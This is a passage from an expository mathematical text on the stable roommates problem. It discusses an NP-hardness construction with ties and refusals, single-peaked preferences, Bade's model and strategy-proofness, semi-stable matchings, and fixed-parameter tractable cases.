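Suppose a B-selector takes v₁₀. Since v₁₀ would rather have v₉, stability requires v₉ to have its first choice, v₈. But v₈ would rather have v₇, so v₇ must have its first choice, v₆. By the same reasoning, v₅ must have v₄ and v₃ must have v₂. Since v₂ would rather have v₁, v₁ must have a partner it likes better than v₂. With v₁₀ already taken, that partner must be an A-selector.

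Each chosen point therefore uses one selector of each type. There are k selectors of each type and all of them need partners, so every stable matching has exactly k chosen points.

### Four colours for the lines

The "partners for colours" in the table prevent us from choosing two joined points. By Vizing's theorem, if no point has more than three lines, we can colour the lines with four colours so that no two lines of the same colour share a point. For each line of colour 1, the construction puts the two points' second agents on each other's lists. Colours 2, 3 and 4 use the fourth, sixth and eighth agents in the same way. If a point has no line of some colour, the corresponding agent's list has no such partner.

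If we choose both ends, u and v, of a line of colour 1, then u₂ and v₂ live with their last choices, u₃ and v₃. Since u₂ and v₂ would rather live with each other, they form a blocking pair. If we do not choose v, v₂ lives with its first choice, v₁, so u₂ and v₂ do not block.

Conversely, if we can choose k points with no two joined, the pairings in the table give a stable matching. Its stability depends on the ties. At a point we did not choose, v₁ lives with v₂ but would prefer any A-selector. Every A-selector already has a partner and is indifferent between that partner and v₁. If the A-selectors had strict preferences, one of them might prefer v₁ to its partner, and the matching would not be stable.

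Suppose lines join point u to v and v to w, and we want to choose two points that are not joined. The construction has 50 agents, 30 for the points and 20 in the selector groups. Choosing u and w gives a stable matching of these agents. If we add a line from u to w, every two points are joined, and the enlarged profile has no stable matching.

### Why the structure does not help

The construction satisfies the single-crossing condition mainly because so few agents rank the same options. If two agents disagree about a pair of options, nobody else ranks both, so every order of the agents satisfies the condition. When more than two agents rank the same two selectors, they all rank them alike, and when more than two selectors accept the same two outsiders, they are all indifferent between them. The condition therefore places almost no restriction here on how the agents' preferences relate to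 one another.

Single-peakedness is harder to arrange, but it helps that most lists have only three or four names, including the agent's own. A strict list of three names is single-peaked as long as the last name is not between the other two on the axis. Matching the colours at both ends of a line also helps, because the construction can then place the agents needed for each line next to one another on the axis.

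The proof also uses the widest definition of single-peakedness with ties. A selector can be indifferent between many outsiders on the same side of it. Black's definition and the single-plateaued condition rule this out. Bredereck and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to other definitions.

### Lists without gaps

The ring of five is no longer single-peaked when refused partners are tied last. Agent 1's favourite partner is 5, so by the interval condition, 1 and 5 must be neighbours on the axis. The other agents' preferences require 2 to be next to 1, 3 next to 2, 4 next to 3, and 5 next to 4. These five pairs form a ring, which cannot fit on a line.

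The hardness construction fails this test too. The favourites of a₁ to a₄ fix the group's order on the axis as a₅, a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄, or its reverse. But a₅ accepts a₁ and a₄ and refuses a₂ and a₃, so its acceptable set has a gap.

If a narcissistic profile is still possibly single-peaked with refused options tied last, and all acceptance is mutual, a stable matching always exists. We can derive this from the result for complete lists:

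1. Tie every agent's refused options last. The profile is now complete, narcissistic and single-peaked, so it has a stable matching, which the pairing method from the last section finds.
2. Separate every pair in this matching who refuse each other, leaving both agents alone.
3. The result is stable. Suppose two agents who accept each other would both gain by getting together. Each of them either kept its partner from step 1 or lost a partner it had ranked last. Either way, it prefers the other agent to its partner from step 1. The two would then have formed a blocking pair in a stable matching, which is a contradiction.

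The argument still holds with ties, including several on the same side of an agent. It also holds for profiles that are single-crossing when refused options are tied for last place, because narcissistic profiles of this kind are single-peaked on the same row. The hardness result for ties and refusals therefore depends on lists with gaps.

If some agents accept others who refuse them, we can use the pairing method directly on the original lists. Whenever an agent accepts nobody who remains, we remove it unmatched. Because the lists have no gaps, every other agent has a neighbour among its best remaining partners, so the method can always continue. Nobody who leaves early can later form a blocking pair, because each agent leaves either with one of its best remaining partners or when it accepts nobody who remains. In the earlier temperature example with four agents and different tolerances,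 the method pairs 2 with 3 and leaves 1 and 4 unmatched, even though deleting the one-sided acceptance from the lists would have made the profile no longer single-peaked.

Without ties, the stable matching is again unique, because any two agents who are each other's first remaining choice must live together. With ties, stable matchings can even differ in size. Suppose four agents stand in a row and accept only their immediate neighbours:

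- Agent 1: 1 ≻ 2
- Agent 2: 2 ≻ 1 ~ 3
- Agent 3: 3 ≻ 2 ~ 4
- Agent 4: 4 ≻ 3

Pairing 2 with 3 is stable, because neither would gain by switching to agent 1 or 4. But {1, 2}, {3, 4} is also stable and gives everyone a partner. In an organ exchange, the second matching would allow twice as many transplants. The pairing method may find either. Chen reports that finding the largest stable matching is NP-hard in general when there are ties.

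The guarantee holds for roommates who refuse only those whose ideal temperature is too far from their own. It may not hold for kidney patients, because blood-type incompatibility can leave gaps in their lists.

### When being single is part of the ranking

In Bade's model, described in the last section, an agent refuses everyone it ranks below itself. Its acceptable set therefore has no gaps either, but the agent is at one end of the set because it is the worst option there. An agent who ranked itself first, as narcissism requires, would refuse everybody, so the existence results for this model and for narcissistic agents apply to different profiles.

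Gale and Shapley's ring of three agents with an unpopular fourth shows that a lack of gaps is not enough. We also need to know where agents place themselves in their own rankings.

Although Bade's model has no ties, it can have several stable matchings, unlike narcissistic profiles without ties or gaps:

- Agent 1: 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1
- Agent 2: 3 ≻ 4 ≻ 2 ≻ 1
- Agent 3: 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4
- Agent 4: 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 3 ≻ 4

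These preferences are single-peaked on the axis 1 ◁ 2 ◁ 3 ◁ 4. The matchings {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, {2, 4} are both stable. The first gives agents 1 and 2 their first choices, and the second gives agents 3 and 4 theirs.

Having two stable matchings gives agents a reason to lie. If a rule chooses {1, 4}, {2, 3}, agent 4 can report 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 ≻ 1, claiming it would rather be single than live with 1. Only the other matching is then stable, and it gives agent 4 its first choice. If the rule chooses {1, 3}, {2, 4}, agent 2 can get its first choice in the same way by reporting 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 4. Bade concludes that with four or more agents, no rule that always chooses a stable matching is strategy-proof.

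Bade's alternative, Dating, starts with everyone single and gradually gives agents better partners without making anyone worse off. It is strategy-proof and efficient, and no agent ends up with a partner it likes less than being single, but it does not guarantee stability.

### If no matching is stable

Semi-stability is a weaker requirement than stability. Herings and Zhou (2026), in *Semi-stability in Roommate Problems*, call a matching semi-stable if it is stable once we forbid some set of pairs, and forbidding fewer of those pairs would leave no stable matching. Their model allows ties and lets agents stay single.

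A semi-stable matching always exists. If we forbid every pair, leaving everyone single is stable, so among the sets of forbidden pairs that allow a stable matching, at least one cannot be shrunk. If the original problem has a stable matching, we don't need to forbid any pairs, and "semi-stable" means the same as "stable".

In the six-agent profile with the ring of five, forbidding any one pair in the ring is enough:

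| Forbidden pair | Semi-stable matching | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | {2, 3}, {4, 5} | 1 and 6 |
| {2, 3} | {1, 5}, {3, 4} | 2 and 6 |
| {3, 4} | {1, 2}, {4, 5} | 3 and 6 |
| {4, 5} | {1, 5}, {2, 3} | 4 and 6 |
| {1, 5} | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | nobody |

Only the last matching gives everyone a partner, but all five are semi-stable. The definition requires that we forbid no more pairs than necessary, regardless of how many agents end up alone.

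Every semi-stable matching is efficient when rankings are strict. When rankings contain ties, Herings and Zhou prove only that no other matching makes every agent strictly better off than a semi-stable matching does, though at least one semi-stable matching is always efficient.

They leave open how hard it is to find a semi-stable matching. With ties, it must be at least as hard as deciding whether a stable matching exists, because we could check a semi-stable matching for blocking pairs. If it has none, it is stable, and if it has any, no stable matching exists. By Bredereck and colleagues' theorem, finding a semi-stable matching is therefore NP-hard even for narcissistic, single-peaked and single-crossing preferences, if agents may have ties and refuse partners.

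Glitzner and Manlove instead try to limit how many blocking pairs any one agent belongs to. All five matchings in the table have only one blocking pair, the forbidden one. But in general, deciding whether some matching puts each agent in at most one blocking pair is NP-complete, even when rankings are strict. So with strict rankings, it is easy to tell whether a stable matching exists, but it can be hard to find a good substitute when none does.

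### Which cases remain manageable

An NP-complete problem may still be manageable if some feature of the input is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a feature of size k if some algorithm solves it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the input, even if it grows very quickly with k.

Chen's survey reports that with ties, deciding whether a stable matching exists is NP-complete even if each agent accepts at most three others. But the problem is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the largest number of pairs that could form at once, considering only who accepts whom. Suppose five homeowners would accept one another or any of 500 tenants, but the tenants accept only homeowners. At most five pairs can form, however many tenants there are. In an ordinary roommates problem where almost everyone can find a partner, the parameter is about half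 the number of agents, so the result is of little use.

A few short ties are also manageable, even when agents refuse partners. We can run the algorithm for strict rankings on every way of breaking the ties, and ten ties of two agents each can be broken in only 1,024 ways.

We could also look for a stable matching in which the agents' total dissatisfaction is at most γ, where an agent's dissatisfaction is the number of agents it strictly prefers to its partner. According to Chen, this problem is fixed-parameter tractable for γ if an unmatched agent's dissatisfaction is the length of its preference list, but NP-complete even for γ = 0 if an unmatched agent's dissatisfaction is zero.

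None of these results relies on single-peaked or single-crossing preferences. Bredereck and colleagues suggest studying how the difficulty of the problem on structured profiles depends on the number of ties, their size and how incomplete the lists are. Their construction uses very incomplete lists; in the example with three points in a row, only 64 of the 1,225 possible pairs accept each other. A single refusal can prevent a stable matching from existing, but this proof does not show that the problem is hard when agents have ties and only a few pairs refuse each other.
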